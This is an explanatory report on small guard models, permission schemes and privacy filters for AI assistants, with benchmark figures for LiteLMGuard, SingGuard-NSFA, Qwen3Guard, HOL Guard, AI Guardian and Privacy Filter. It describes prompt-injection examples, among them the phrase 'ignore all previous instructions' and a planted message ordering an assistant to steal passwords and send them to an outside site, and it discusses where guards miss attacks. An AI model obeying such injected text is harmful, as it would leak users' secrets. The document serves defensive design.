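| ELECTRA | 97.75% | 2.92% | 1.61% |
| MobileBERT | 95.08% | 5.83% | 4.03% |
| AvgWordVec | 94.67% | 5.00% | 5.65% |
| CNN-LSTM, trained from scratch | 94.47% | 6.67% | 4.44% |

The researchers chose ELECTRA, an encoder with 15 million parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take up about 30 MB, compared with 440 MB for Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4. ELECTRA's percentages are not very precise because they are based on 11 mistakes on 488 prompts. The paper also doesn't specify whether "positive" means a prompt to answer or a prompt to refuse, so the guard wrongly blocked either 2.92% or 1.61% of harmless prompts.

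For the phone tests, the researchers built an Android chat app that could turn the guard on and off. They used it with seven quantized models of 1.9 to 3.8 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma, Phi and Llama. The harmful requests came from two public collections of 50 and 120 prompts. The researchers sent each request in plain form and in two disguised forms.

Without the guard, three of the seven models (Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5) answered more than 80% of the plain harmful requests. The experiment didn't include full-precision versions of the models, so it can't show how much of this was due to quantization.

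The paper measures the guard's benefit as the relative drop in unsafe answers:

relative safety effectiveness = 1 − (unsafe response rate with the guard ÷ unsafe response rate without it)

LiteLMGuard reduced unsafe answers by at least 87% on average. For comparison, if a model gave unsafe answers to 80% of requests without a guard and 10% with one, the reduction would be 87.5%.

As a filter, LiteLMGuard classified 94% of the prompts correctly. Of the guards compared, only Google's much larger ShieldGemma did better. Both collections contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that blocked everything would score 100%, and these results don't measure false alarms. The only evidence on false alarms comes from the 488 prompts described above, which GPT-4o wrote in the same way as the training data.

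The researchers measured an average latency of about 135 milliseconds per prompt across three phones: a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21. Averages for each phone and set of prompts ranged from about 105 to 157 milliseconds, although some checks on the Pixel 8 took up to 480. Even the slowest check took about a tenth as long as MobileGrail's fastest version, which has to interpret a whole screen.

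LiteLMGuard is fast partly because it checks only the user's prompt and gives a yes-or-no answer. In the examples at the start of this section, it could catch the scam message, but it wouldn't check the restaurant's web page or the command to delete every photo.

### SingGuard-NSFA

SingGuard-NSFA, which Ant Group released in July 2026, covers more of the risks that come with tool use. NSFA stands for "Not Secure For Agents", and an agent is an AI system that can take actions. The SingGuard team's paper divides these risks into 7 broad domains and 185 specific variants, of which 160 concern the text that goes into the assistant and 25 concern its output. The input domains are prompt injection, malicious code, theft of sensitive information, dangerous operations and resource abuse (requests that waste large amounts of computation).

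The team gave the definition of each variant to 74 open language models, which wrote pairs of risky and harmless examples. In one pair, the risky example tells an assistant to ignore all previous instructions, while the harmless one asks it to ignore the user's previous question and start a new topic. Another model labelled each example, and the team discarded any whose label didn't match the intended one. The team then translated the rest into up to 132 other languages, and a larger model checked the labels again. The final data contain about 935,000 inputs and 274,000 outputs.

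The guard comes in four sizes, from 800 million to 9 billion parameters. In generative mode, one of its two modes, it writes an analysis and then lists the domains that apply. This takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds, and the team recommends this mode for audits and human review.

In classification mode, the guard reads the text once and passes its final list of numbers to separate classification heads, with one head per domain. The team trained the heads after freezing the main network, which means that its weights no longer changed. A developer can therefore add a head for a new risk without affecting the others. The paper gives this example of scores for a message that orders an assistant to ignore its instructions, read stored passwords and send them to an outside website:

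| Domain | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 99.83% |
| Dangerous operations | 98.92% |
| Theft of sensitive information | 97.45% |
| Resource abuse | 0.07% |
| Malicious code | 0.03% |

The scores don't add up to 100% because each head makes a separate yes-or-no prediction. By default, the guard flags the message if any score is above 50%, but a developer can set a different threshold for each domain.

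Extra heads add very little time because they all use the same reading of the text. In the smallest model, going from 5 heads to 50,000 raised the total time from 45 to 54 milliseconds. Switching adapters would usually add much more delay.

The 45 to 57 milliseconds per item that Help Net Security reported was measured on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. The largest model has 11 times as many parameters as the smallest but took only slightly longer. This suggests that model size has little effect on speed on such a powerful card. It would probably matter much more on a phone, but the paper gives no phone timings.

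The paper reports an F1 above 94% on only two of the project's three tests, although Help Net Security reported it for all three. The SingGuard team built those two tests from its own list of risks and adapted the third from five public datasets. The results below are for the smallest model in classification mode. The paper doesn't report false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its precision, recall and item counts.

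| Test | F1 | Precision | Recall | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, built by the team | 94.1% | 91.7% | 96.7% | About 8% |
| Outputs, built by the team | 97.8% | 97.0% | 98.6% | About 3% |
| Inputs, adapted from public datasets | 88.2% | 81.0% | 96.9% | About 47% |

On the third test, the guard wrongly flagged nearly half of the harmless items. The F1 score reflects little of this problem because about two-thirds of the items are risky. By the same calculation, Llama Guard 3-8B wrongly flagged about 51% of the harmless items, so they may be unusually hard to recognise as harmless. The test is drawn from security datasets, and ordinary requests might cause fewer false alarms.

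The third test may also make injections easier to catch, because the team cut the injected instructions out of the surrounding material and gave them to the guard as separate messages. On a phone, the guard would have to find them inside a long email or web page.

The team acknowledges that its results may be inflated because it built the risk list, the training data and most of the tests itself. To limit this, it used different instructions to generate the test items, removed items that closely resembled the training data, and kept only labels that at least four of seven models agreed on.

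SingGuard-NSFA leaves out violence, pornography and drugs, which ordinary content guards already cover. Those guards do poorly on security threats. Llama Guard 3-8B caught 52.5% of the risky items in the SingGuard team's input test. After the team froze the model and added heads trained on the SingGuard data, it caught 94.1%, but its precision dropped from 95.1% to about 78%. The team also added a content-safety head to its own 9-billion-parameter model, which then came within 1 percentage point of the best F1 on two content tests. One guard can therefore cover both kinds of risk, although the team tried this only with its largest model.

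### How the smallest guards compare

Guards are hard to compare across papers because each paper uses its own tests and settings, but Oblakov and colleagues ran 15 guards through the same tests. The table shows the five with 1 billion parameters or fewer, followed by the largest Qwen3Guard. Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat are public tests of harmful content.

| Guard | Parameters | Aegis 2.0 prompts, F1 | Aegis 2.0 replies, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 | English prompt injection, recall | Median time |
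|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 86% | 77% | 53% | 87% | 17 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 85% | 82% | 55% | 73% | 37 ms |
| PolyGuard Smol | 0.5 billion | 85% | 73% | 44% | 79% | 77 ms |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 82% | 80% | 51% | 88% | 14 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 73% | 61% | 18% | 68% | 21 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, largest version | 8 billion | 86% | 84% | 58% | 83% | 153 ms |

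The smallest Qwen3Guard comes within 3 percentage points of the largest on all three content tests, but it catches noticeably fewer injections. Llama Guard 3 1B, from 2024, has the lowest score in every column. The injection test contains only attacks, so it doesn't penalise guards for false alarms. The times are not phone timings and are useful only for comparing guards within this experiment.

Oblakov and his co-authors developed HiveTraceGuard-Pro. At least 21% of the Aegis prompts overlap with its training data, so its scores are less reliable than the others. They report that across all their tests the guard wrongly flagged 26.8% of harmless items and missed 15.6% of harmful ones.

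The Qwen report gives its smallest guard an average F1 of 88.1% on seven English prompt tests, using whichever mode scored higher on each test. A phone maker couldn't choose modes this way because it wouldn't know the right answers in advance. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 85%. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports 90.9% on the same seven tests for its developers' own 800-million-parameter guard.

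Google's ShieldGemma comes in a 2-billion-parameter version, but the Qwen report tested the 9-billion-parameter one. The larger model averaged 70.4% on the seven English tests, well behind the smallest Qwen3Guard. Training data may be part of the reason. *TRACE* (2026) lists 10,500 training examples for ShieldGemma and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard. On a multilingual test in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), however, ShieldGemma scored 86.0%, compared with 82.6% for the smallest Qwen3Guard in its better mode.

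Recent versions of IBM's Granite Guardian have 5 to 8 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, 8 billion parameters take up about 4 GB, which is too much for most phone uses. A larger guard also doesn't always give fewer false alarms. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) compared its own 184-million-parameter classifier with Granite Guardian 3.3 8B on 532 harmless items. The small classifier wrongly flagged 47.4% of them and Granite flagged 54.9%, though Granite did better on several tests of clearly harmful requests.

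Most of these comparisons come from companies or teams with a guard of their own. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is an exception, and it tested 33 systems, including dedicated guards and general models such as GPT-5.4. The best guards detected 93% to 96% of harmful content, about the same as the best general models, and a typical guard was about five times faster. The content tests left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to judge. The locally run models used a data-centre graphics card, so the study doesn't show how fast guards would be on a phone.

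### What small guards miss

Any of these guards can fail against someone who deliberately tries to get past it, but small guards also miss dangers in ordinary text.

A guard can miss a dangerous request when the context is spread over several messages. A user might mention that a former partner has moved away and cut off contact, then ask three messages later how to work out where a photo was taken. The question looks harmless without the earlier message. SingGuard-NSFA and LiteLMGuard judge each message separately, so they would miss the connection.

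Giving the guard the whole conversation slows each check, and the conversation may not fit in a small model's context window. IBM's smallest Granite Guardian, a 38-million-parameter detector of toxic language, can read only 512 tokens at once. When *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) gave it 1,736 pairs of prompts and replies, 1,042 reached the limit and had their endings cut off.

Less common languages are another weakness. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test of harmful prompts, the smallest Qwen3Guard in strict mode had an F1 of 90.2% in English but averaged 72.2% across 30 less common languages. The 8-billion-parameter version fell less than half as far, from 92.1% to 83.9%. Training data probably contribute to these drops, since Chinese and English make up nearly half of Qwen3Guard's examples. The drop was much smaller on a test of replies, where the small model scored 75.7% in English and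 averaged 72.8% across eight less common languages.

Small guards also lack facts. A text message that asks the user to call the bank on a certain number reads the same whether the number is real or fake, so a guard can't tell which it is from the wording. It could check the number against a list of official ones.

Specialist subjects cause similar problems. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* tested IBM's detector on biology questions whose answers could help with both research and weapons. With two main models, the detector intervened on 4.4% and 7.7% of legitimate requests, but it showed no ability to distinguish levels of risk. Dangerous questions can be polite and technical, with little toxic language to detect. The missing endings may also have contributed, and the study couldn't separate the two causes.

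## How does a guard decide which permissions a request should get?

A permission lets a program use something on the device, such as a file, the camera or the calendar. Phones already have two kinds of permission for apps. An app receives install-time permissions when the user installs it, from a list its developer wrote in advance. It asks the user for runtime permissions while it is running, for example when a map app first needs the phone's location.

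Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that neither kind suits an AI assistant. Install-time permissions assume that the developer knows what the program will need, but an assistant's needs depend on what the user asks and what comes up during the task. A developer who had to list them in advance would end up listing almost everything on the phone. Install-time permissions can still work for linking accounts, such as an email account the user connects once.

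Runtime permissions work for ordinary apps because most apps need only a few permissions. The blood-test request alone needs access to a file, an email account and a calendar, and a day of similar requests could produce dozens of prompts. People who see too many prompts start approving them without reading them, a problem known as permission fatigue.

Phone permissions are too broad for deciding what a single request should be allowed to do, because they usually give an app access to a whole type of data. Someone who lets an assistant use the calendar to add one appointment may also be letting it read and delete every other entry until they withdraw the permission.

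### The narrowest permissions for one task

The usual approach in computer security is the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. Wu and colleagues explain that developers tend instead to give an assistant access to everything, because it can use only the tools and data it has been told about.

For "Email my blood test results to Dr Lee and book the earliest follow-up", a guard could work out the narrowest permissions in four steps:

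1. List the actions the user asked for, which are sending the results and booking an appointment.
2. List what each action requires. Sending the results requires a file and an email address. Booking requires a calendar entry.
3. Replace each type of data with a specific item, such as "the blood test file" instead of "files".
4. Limit how many times the assistant can use each permission, and end all of them when the task is finished.

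| Broad permission | Narrow permission | What the narrow permission prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | Read the blood test file | Reading other medical records or bank statements |
| Send email | Send one email with that file to Dr Lee's address | Sending a copy to an address hidden in the file |
| Use the calendar | Add one entry | Deleting entries or reading about other appointments |

The word "earliest" makes the calendar permission harder to define, because the assistant has to know when the user is free. Reading the calendar would reveal what every other appointment is about. Policy code could avoid this by giving the assistant only a list of free hours.

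The guard also can't fill in the appointment time at the start, since the clinic hasn't offered one yet. It could leave the time open and let the clinic's reply supply it. The reply should be able to fill in the time but not add new kinds of access. If it contained an instruction to forward the user's contacts, the assistant would have no permission to do so.

### Need, consent and match

A guard has to answer three separate questions about each access:

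- **Need:** does the task require this access?
- **Consent:** would this user allow it?
- **Match:** does the proposed tool call do what the user asked?

The answers can differ, as these examples show:

| Proposed action | Need | Consent | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a travel tool the user's passport number to book a domestic flight | No | Perhaps, if the user trusts the tool | Yes, the call books the right flight |
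| Give a tax tool the user's Social Security number to file a tax return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Refund €19 when the user asked for a refund of 19 cents | Yes, the task needs access to refunds | Yes, the user asked for a refund | No, the amount is wrong |

A guard can estimate need and consent before the main model acts, but it can check the match only after the main model proposes a tool call. Need depends mostly on the task, consent on the person, and match on the exact details of the call.

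### Predicting what a user would allow

Wu and colleagues studied whether a program could learn a person's preferences and answer permission requests on that person's behalf.

Researchers recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and removed two for invalid answers. Each person imagined training a futuristic personal assistant. The scenarios covered eight areas of life, including health, travel and finance. They involved 21 tools, such as a calendar, a banking app and a hospital booking service.

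Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with these tools. For each piece of data, they could choose "always share", "share, but ask next time", "don't share, but ask next time" or "never share". Five questions included data that the task didn't need, to imitate a mistaken or dishonest assistant. Every question carried a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much.

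Participants' preferences depended heavily on the subject. They chose "always share" 55.6% of the time for entertainment but only 22.2% of the time for finance. They were fairly consistent on entertainment and smart-home tasks, where about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything, compared with between 32% and 44% for shopping, finance and travel.

The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's choices from two sources:

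- **The user's own history.** The program gives OpenAI's o3-mini, a general language model, a prompt with the user's earlier permission decisions, age range, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy. The model uses these examples to answer a new request without any retraining, a method called in-context learning.
- **Similar users.** Collaborative filtering, the method that shopping sites use for recommendations, predicts a choice from the choices of people with similar histories. Here it learns a list of numbers for each user and each permission request. It multiplies the two lists together item by item and adds up the results. A higher total means that the user is more likely to agree.

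The combined model adds predictions from similar users to o3-mini's prompt as further examples. It includes only high-confidence predictions, which cover 35% of requests, because adding the rest made the results worse.

The test used 7,563 decisions from 181 participants. Each person's questions were divided into five groups, and the model predicted the answers in each group from that person's answers in the other four. The last row below is a simple comparison, calculated from the 5,244 decisions in which participants allowed access.

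| Method | Accuracy | Share of requests it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Combined model | 85.1% | 100% |
| Combined model, high confidence only | 94.4% | 25.9% |
| Similar users only, high confidence only | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| User's own history only, high confidence only | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Combined model with no history for the user | 66.9% | 100% |
| Combined model with history from 1 to 4 requests | 77.7% | 100% |
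| Allowing every request | 69.3% | 100% |

The 94.4% figure in the paper's abstract covers only about a quarter of the requests, and the user would still have to decide the rest. If an assistant needed eight pieces of data for a task, the model would decide about two and the user would see about six prompts.

Letting the model decide everything would remove the prompts but cause more mistakes. The blood-test request needs three permissions. If the model is right about each one 85.1% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 62% chance of getting all three right.

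The model also needs some history to be useful. Without any, it is slightly less accurate than a program that allows every access. The comparison is a little unfair, since that program allows everything users refused, while the model without history allowed only 30.6% of those accesses. But the model also blocked about a third of the accesses that users had allowed.

Precision and recall mean something different here than in a test for harmful content, because the researchers counted a granted permission as the positive result. Users had agreed to 92.8% of the accesses that the combined model approved (its precision), and the model approved 85.2% of the accesses that users had agreed to (its recall). It also approved 15.2% of the accesses that users had refused, or roughly 350 of 2,319, which matters more for privacy than either of the other figures.

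The test also left out the hardest cases, because the researchers kept only "always share" and "never share" answers and dropped any that included "ask next time". On average, participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7% of the time, so more than half of their answers were excluded. The accuracy figures therefore apply mainly to decisions people had already made up their minds about.

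The model's accuracy varied from person to person. It predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of users but averaged 69.7% accuracy for the least predictable fifth. One participant readily shared data about travel and health but not about shopping or finance, and the model's accuracy for that person was 49%.

The type of data also mattered. Participants mostly agreed with each other about sharing medical test results, so the file in the blood-test request would be one of the easier cases. Payment details were much harder. The model refused 87.5% of the requests for them that users would have allowed, so it would have interrupted many ordinary purchases.

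Wu and colleagues call their model a proof of concept. It can't run on a phone as it stands because it sends a user's permission history to o3-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers. That history is itself private, since it reveals what the user doesn't want to share. A local version would need a smaller model, which the researchers didn't test, and a way to learn from similar users without a company collecting everyone's choices. The study covers only the prediction and doesn't address how the device would enforce it.

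### Is past consent enough?

The argument for automatic consent is that asking users each time also works poorly, since permission fatigue leaves them with little real control. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on voice assistants in which users wanted control but disliked frequent interruptions and preferred automatic decisions.

The study's own results count against it, because participants often shared more than the task required. Only 3% never did. Nine in ten shared unnecessary data in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw, even though every question included a warning.

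Some of this came from misunderstanding. Before deciding on permissions, participants picked the data they thought each task needed. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was needed, and about 38% of the time when they recognised it wasn't. A guard that learned from these choices would repeat them, so a high score for predicting consent could mean it was good at copying people's mistakes.

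Earlier consent can also be a poor guide to a new situation. In the travel scenarios, participants gave the assistant permanent access to a calendar 43.9% of the time but to cloud storage only 17.8% of the time, because the storage held documents such as passport scans. A guard that treated "travel" as one category would miss this difference. People's opinions also change. When the assistant asked for unnecessary data, more participants chose "never share" at least once, and fewer chose "always share".

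However, the scenarios were imaginary, and people might be more careful when their own passport or bank account is at risk. They might also be less careful, because the researchers began by asking about privacy to make participants think about it, and most people using an assistant get no such reminder.

Past consent is better evidence of what a person will tolerate than of what a task needs. A sensible design would therefore check need first and use predicted consent only to decide whether to show a prompt. For example, a tool that books domestic flights would not get a passport number, even if the user always shares it. If the model predicts a refusal, the assistant should ask the user instead of silently dropping the request, since the figures for payment details suggest that many predicted refusals would be wrong.

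### A refund of the wrong amount

A tool call can be wrong even when the task needs the access and the user has agreed to it. Eisele found an example when he tested Tev1, a local decision model, as a check on refunds.

One of his test requests was "Refund exactly 19 cents for order 4712." He paired it with a proposed tool call that had the right order number but the wrong amount, 1,900 cents. His program used Tev1 to classify the request as an order lookup, a refund or something else, and to check whether the proposed call matched the request.

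Tev1 gave the match a score of 0.936. Eisele had set the program to allow calls that scored at least 0.90, so it accepted a refund of €19 instead of €0.19. The program also limited automatic refunds to €100, but this refund was below the limit. The refund was only a simulation.

Raising the threshold would be a weak solution. A threshold of 0.95 would have stopped this call, but it would also have stopped correct calls that scored 0.94, and another call with a wrong amount might score 0.96. The underlying problem is that one score covers the whole call. The action and the order number were both right, and a model can give too little weight to the one wrong detail.

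Ordinary code can compare two numbers exactly. The check has three steps:

1. Extract the amount from the user's sentence, which gives 19 cents.
2. Read the amount in the proposed call, which is 1,900 cents.
3. Stop the call if the two differ.

The first step, working out the amount the user asked for, can be difficult. A short pattern can recognise "19 cents", but "refund the delivery fee" requires looking up the order, and "give her some of it back" doesn't specify an amount. A model could help interpret the request, as long as it doesn't see the proposed call, since a wrong number there might influence its answer. If the amount is still unclear, the program can show the user the exact sum in the call and ask for confirmation.

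Another improvement is to ask the model several narrow questions and combine the answers in code. Tech Trenches describes an engineer's test of Jev, the cloud model that inspired Tev1, on 130 computer commands the engineer compiled by hand. Splitting one broad question into separate ones cut false positives from 14.5% to 1.8%. The difference is fewer than 20 commands, and the engineer didn't try the approach with another kind of model.

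The engineer also ran Jev on 1,105 cases from InjecAgent, a public test of prompt injection against assistants that use tools. When the program accepted only answers with at least 90% certainty, it decided 41.1% of the cases and made no mistakes. Eisele's refund scored above 0.90 and was wrong, so a developer can't assume the same threshold will be equally safe with another model or task.

### What to leave to code and what to leave to a model

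Eisele's program already uses code for facts the developer knows. A fixed list records that one tool reads orders and another issues refunds, so the model doesn't have to work out which one changes anything. Code also checks that each call has the right format and that the order belongs to the person asking.

The same division would work for the blood-test request:

| Check | Best done by | Reason |
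|---|---|---|
| Is the email address the one saved for Dr Lee? | Code | The two addresses must be identical |
| Has the assistant already sent its one permitted email? | Code | Counting is exact, and small models do it unreliably |
| Is the task over, so that the permissions have ended? | Code | The program can keep a record |
| Does the calendar call add an entry or delete one? | Code | The tool's name and settings give the answer |
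| Which file does "my blood test results" refer to? | Model, then the user if two files fit | The answer depends on meaning |
| Does the text of the email reveal something the user didn't ask to share? | Model | The wording could take any form |
| Would this user want a prompt? | Model, within limits set by code | The answer depends on the person's habits |

Code gives the same result every time, and a cleverly worded message can't make it skip a rule. But it covers only the cases its developer expected. If the user has two contacts named Lee, a check for an exact address works only after someone or something has picked the right Lee.

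Code can also enforce a model's judgement. In this example, the model might identify the blood test file, and code would then stop the assistant from opening any other file. If the model picks the wrong file, the code will enforce the wrong choice, so the user should see the file's name before the email goes out.

### HOL Guard and AI Guardian

Two recent products check an assistant's actions on the user's own computer. Both are mainly for programmers, whose assistants can run commands, install software and read files.

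HOL Guard is a free, open-source tool that works with assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. HOL, the company that makes it, describes its purpose in *Trust Before Install* as deciding what an assistant may do before a tool call completes. Help Net Security's *HOL Guard* lists four settings, called Gentle, Balanced, Strict and Paranoid. In Balanced, the default, the tool responds in three ways:

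- It asks the user about access to passwords and other secrets, destructive or disguised commands, signs of prompt injection and dangerous calls to outside tools.
- It warns about network traffic leaving the computer and about scripts that come with software packages.
- It blocks attempts to get around HOL Guard itself.

Strict also reacts to weaker signs of danger, and Paranoid interrupts whenever an outside tool server does something unfamiliar.

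HOL Guard checks each command for known patterns and breaks it into parts, including any commands hidden inside it. It also considers which files a command touches, where it sends data and whether a program has changed. By this description, it is mostly policy code and not a guard model. Its detection rules are public, so an attacker could probably reword a command to avoid the simplest patterns. Help Net Security expects the checks on a command's behaviour to be harder to fool.

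According to HOL's *get started*, HOL Guard gives priority to the user's saved decisions, then the current project's settings, then the user's general settings, and finally its own recommendation. An old approval could therefore override a stricter general rule that the user adds later.

One setting reduces this risk by requiring a new approval when a tool's hash changes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. The setting protects a user who approved a harmless tool that an attacker later modified. It doesn't help if the tool stays the same but the assistant starts using it for something else. HOL also offers a narrower option that lets the user approve one exact action a single time.

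The security company Bitdefender launched AI Guardian as a free public beta for Mac computers in September 2026. It supports two assistants, Claude Code and OpenClaw. AI Guardian sets a baseline of permitted tools, files and actions, compares each attempted action with that baseline, and then allows, flags or blocks the action. It also looks for hidden instructions, altered tools and attempts to read passwords or access keys.

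FutureFive's *Bitdefender launches AI Guardian beta for Mac agents* (2026) reports that AI Guardian analyzes prompts on the computer but uses Bitdefender's cloud services for some other checks, including looking up the reputation of web addresses. That lookup could matter for privacy, because a web address can contain a search term, an account name or a link to a private document.

The two products share some problems with phone permissions. AI Guardian's baseline is set in advance, like an install-time list, so it may not fit a task whose needs emerge along the way. HOL Guard's prompts resemble runtime permissions and could become just as tiring. An example screen from HOL shows the tool pausing "bun test", a command that runs a software project's tests, which programmers may do many times a day. The pause has some justification, since tests run code that an attacker might have changed.

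There is little independent evidence for either product. HOL Guard's typical check takes less than 50 milliseconds, according to Help Net Security, which doesn't name the hardware. HOL says the tool is "not a complete prompt-injection preventer". Its president, Michael Kantor, told Help Net Security that the company doesn't know how many users switch to a gentler setting or stop using the tool, because it collects no usage data by default. The package has more than 552,000 downloads, but the download count doesn't measure how many people still use it.

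Bitdefender's announcement gives no figures for how many attacks AI Guardian catches or how often it interrupts harmless work. It cites research on the underlying problem, in which an average of 36.5% of more than 1,300 attempts to manipulate assistants through poisoned tools succeeded across 20 assistants. That figure doesn't measure AI Guardian's performance. A useful test would run the same attacks with AI Guardian on and off, and add ordinary tasks to count false alarms.

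Users can gather some evidence themselves, because both products record what they allow and block. Help Net Security suggests reading a week of HOL Guard's records to see whether its interruptions caught anything the user would have missed.

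## How does a guard recognise sensitive data?

A guard can search a text for specific items, such as a card number or a home address. It can also judge what a whole message reveals and whether the recipient should have that information. Searching for items is easier, and *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) notes that existing methods focus on it.

### Pattern rules

The simplest detector is a pattern rule, which searches for text of a fixed form. Payment card numbers suit this method because they have a known length and a built-in test, the Luhn check:

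1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9.
3. Add up all the digits. In a valid card number, the total is a multiple of 10.

The number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which developers use to test payment software, has a total of 30 and passes. Changing the last digit to 2 makes the total 31, and the number fails. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes by chance, so the check rules out most order numbers and tracking codes, but not all.

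Some access keys, which programs use like passwords, are just as easy to find. One common type of key for Amazon's cloud service is "AKIA" followed by 16 capital letters or digits. Checking for this pattern takes almost no memory or time. But a password such as "bluebird77" has no fixed form, and a card number written out in words doesn't match a rule that looks for digits.

Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used free tool, combines pattern rules with a model that recognises names. *PlanTwin* (2026) warns that such combinations often miss identifiers specific to one field of work, as well as secrets in code or configuration files.

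The number of rules needed also grows quickly. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of personal data exposed through links in text messages, looked for 66 types of PII. Rules for all of them would have needed to cover many languages and web page layouts, so the researchers used a language model to find candidates and checked the results by hand. They also point out that a name on a web page might identify the user, belong to a company's public details or have nothing to do with either. The name looks the same in all three cases, so a detector has to use the surrounding words.

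### Token classification

A token classifier uses those words. It reads the whole text and gives every token a label. A common set of labels marks where each item begins and ends:

- **B** begins an item.
- **I** is inside an item.
- **E** ends an item.
- **S** is a single-token item.
- **O** is outside any item.

For the sentence "Call Maya Chen on 555 0124", the correct labels are as follows, assuming that each word or number is one token:

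| Token | Label |
|---|---|
| Call | O |
| Maya | B-person |
| Chen | E-person |
| on | O |
| 555 | B-phone |
| 0124 | E-phone |

A program can then replace everything from B to E with a placeholder, giving "Call [PERSON] on [PHONE]".

The classifier doesn't produce these labels directly. It produces a probability for every possible label of every token, and picking the likeliest label for each token separately can give a sequence that makes no sense. Suppose it gives these invented probabilities:

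| Token | O | B-person | E-person | S-person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Chen | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The most likely label for "Maya" is S, and the most likely for "Chen" is E. But E can't follow S, because an item can't end without beginning. A decoder avoids this by comparing whole sequences and allowing only valid ones. B followed by E scores 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, while S followed by S scores 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.11. The decoder therefore chooses B and E, which marks "Maya Chen" as one name.

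If each token can have 33 labels, six tokens have about 1.3 billion possible label sequences. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. It moves through the text one token at a time and keeps only the best sequence so far for each possible label of the current token, which takes about 1,000 comparisons per token.

Developers can also adjust the decoder to flag more or less text. Suppose the word "Rose" has a 0.6 probability of being outside any item and a 0.4 probability of being a name. The decoder would normally leave it unmasked. If the developer doubles the score for starting an item, the name label scores 0.8 and the decoder chooses it. This raises recall, but the program will also mask "Rose" more often when it means the flower.

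### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a token classifier that works this way. It looks for eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords and access keys. Except for account numbers and secrets, the categories cover only data tied to a private person. The classifier uses 33 labels, four boundary labels for each category plus O.

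*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that uses only 50 million for each token. The model is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only a few of its many blocks of parameters, called experts, at a time. Each of its eight layers has 128 experts and selects four for each token.

This design reduces computation much more than memory. Each active parameter needs roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 100 million operations instead of 3 billion. But the next token may need different experts, so the device has to keep all of them in memory. The model takes up about 3 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and would still take up about 750 MB at 4 bits. OpenAI says the model is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser, but gives no timings for phones.

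Privacy Filter accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, but each of its eight layers combines information from only 128 tokens on either side of the current one. A clue can therefore influence a label at most about 1,000 tokens away. De Bourcy and colleagues tested distant clues with messages in which a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the gap grew. They suggest that the training data contained too few such examples, but beyond about 1,000 tokens the design itself would prevent the model from connecting the two.

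### How accurate is it?

The 96% F1 that OpenAI advertises comes from PII-Masking-300k, a public set of artificial texts. This score is calculated per token, so a filter that masks "Maya" but leaves "Chen" gets half the credit for that name. The F1 falls to 92.6% when only complete items with exact boundaries count.

| Test | Precision (tokens) | Recall (tokens) | F1 (tokens) | F1 (complete items) |
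|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 94.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.6% |
| PII-Masking-300k, corrected | 96.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| Secrets in computer code | 74.7% | 96.5% | 84.2% | 61.7% |
| Medical and legal questions | 41.4% | 79.5% | 54.5% | Not given |

OpenAI corrected the first test's labels because they had missed personal data that the filter found. GPT-5.4 reviewed the disputed items and classified about 10,000 of them as real personal data, and people who checked 100 of these decisions agreed with every one. OpenAI tried the same review on items the filter had failed to flag, but GPT-5.4's decisions matched people's only 85% of the time, so OpenAI left those labels unchanged. The corrected score is therefore slightly one-sided, because the correction removed only apparent false alarms.

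The filter scored low on medical and legal questions partly because that test defines PII differently. It counts only data about the person asking, so masking a doctor's name is scored as a mistake. Further training on 10% of the test's training examples raised the filter's F1 to 96.2%. A company with its own definition could also train the filter further, but a user couldn't change the categories through a settings menu.

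The filter also depends heavily on clues in the surrounding text. De Bourcy and colleagues tested it on personal data with no clue, with a clue before the data ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571") and with a clue after the data. The table shows the recall for each version.

| Type of data | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96.2% | 100% | 97.4% |
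| Phone number | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Date | 22.0% | 89.4% | 49.6% |
| Password or key | 36.1% | 70.8% | 41.6% |
| Address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| All types | 58.4% | 86.3% | 70.5% |

On a phone, people often answer a question with just a number or a street. A guard that passes the filter only the latest message would remove the question that helps show whether the answer is sensitive. The filter also often missed data in unusual formats, finding 67.4% of data with digits written as words and 63.1% of data with extra spaces.

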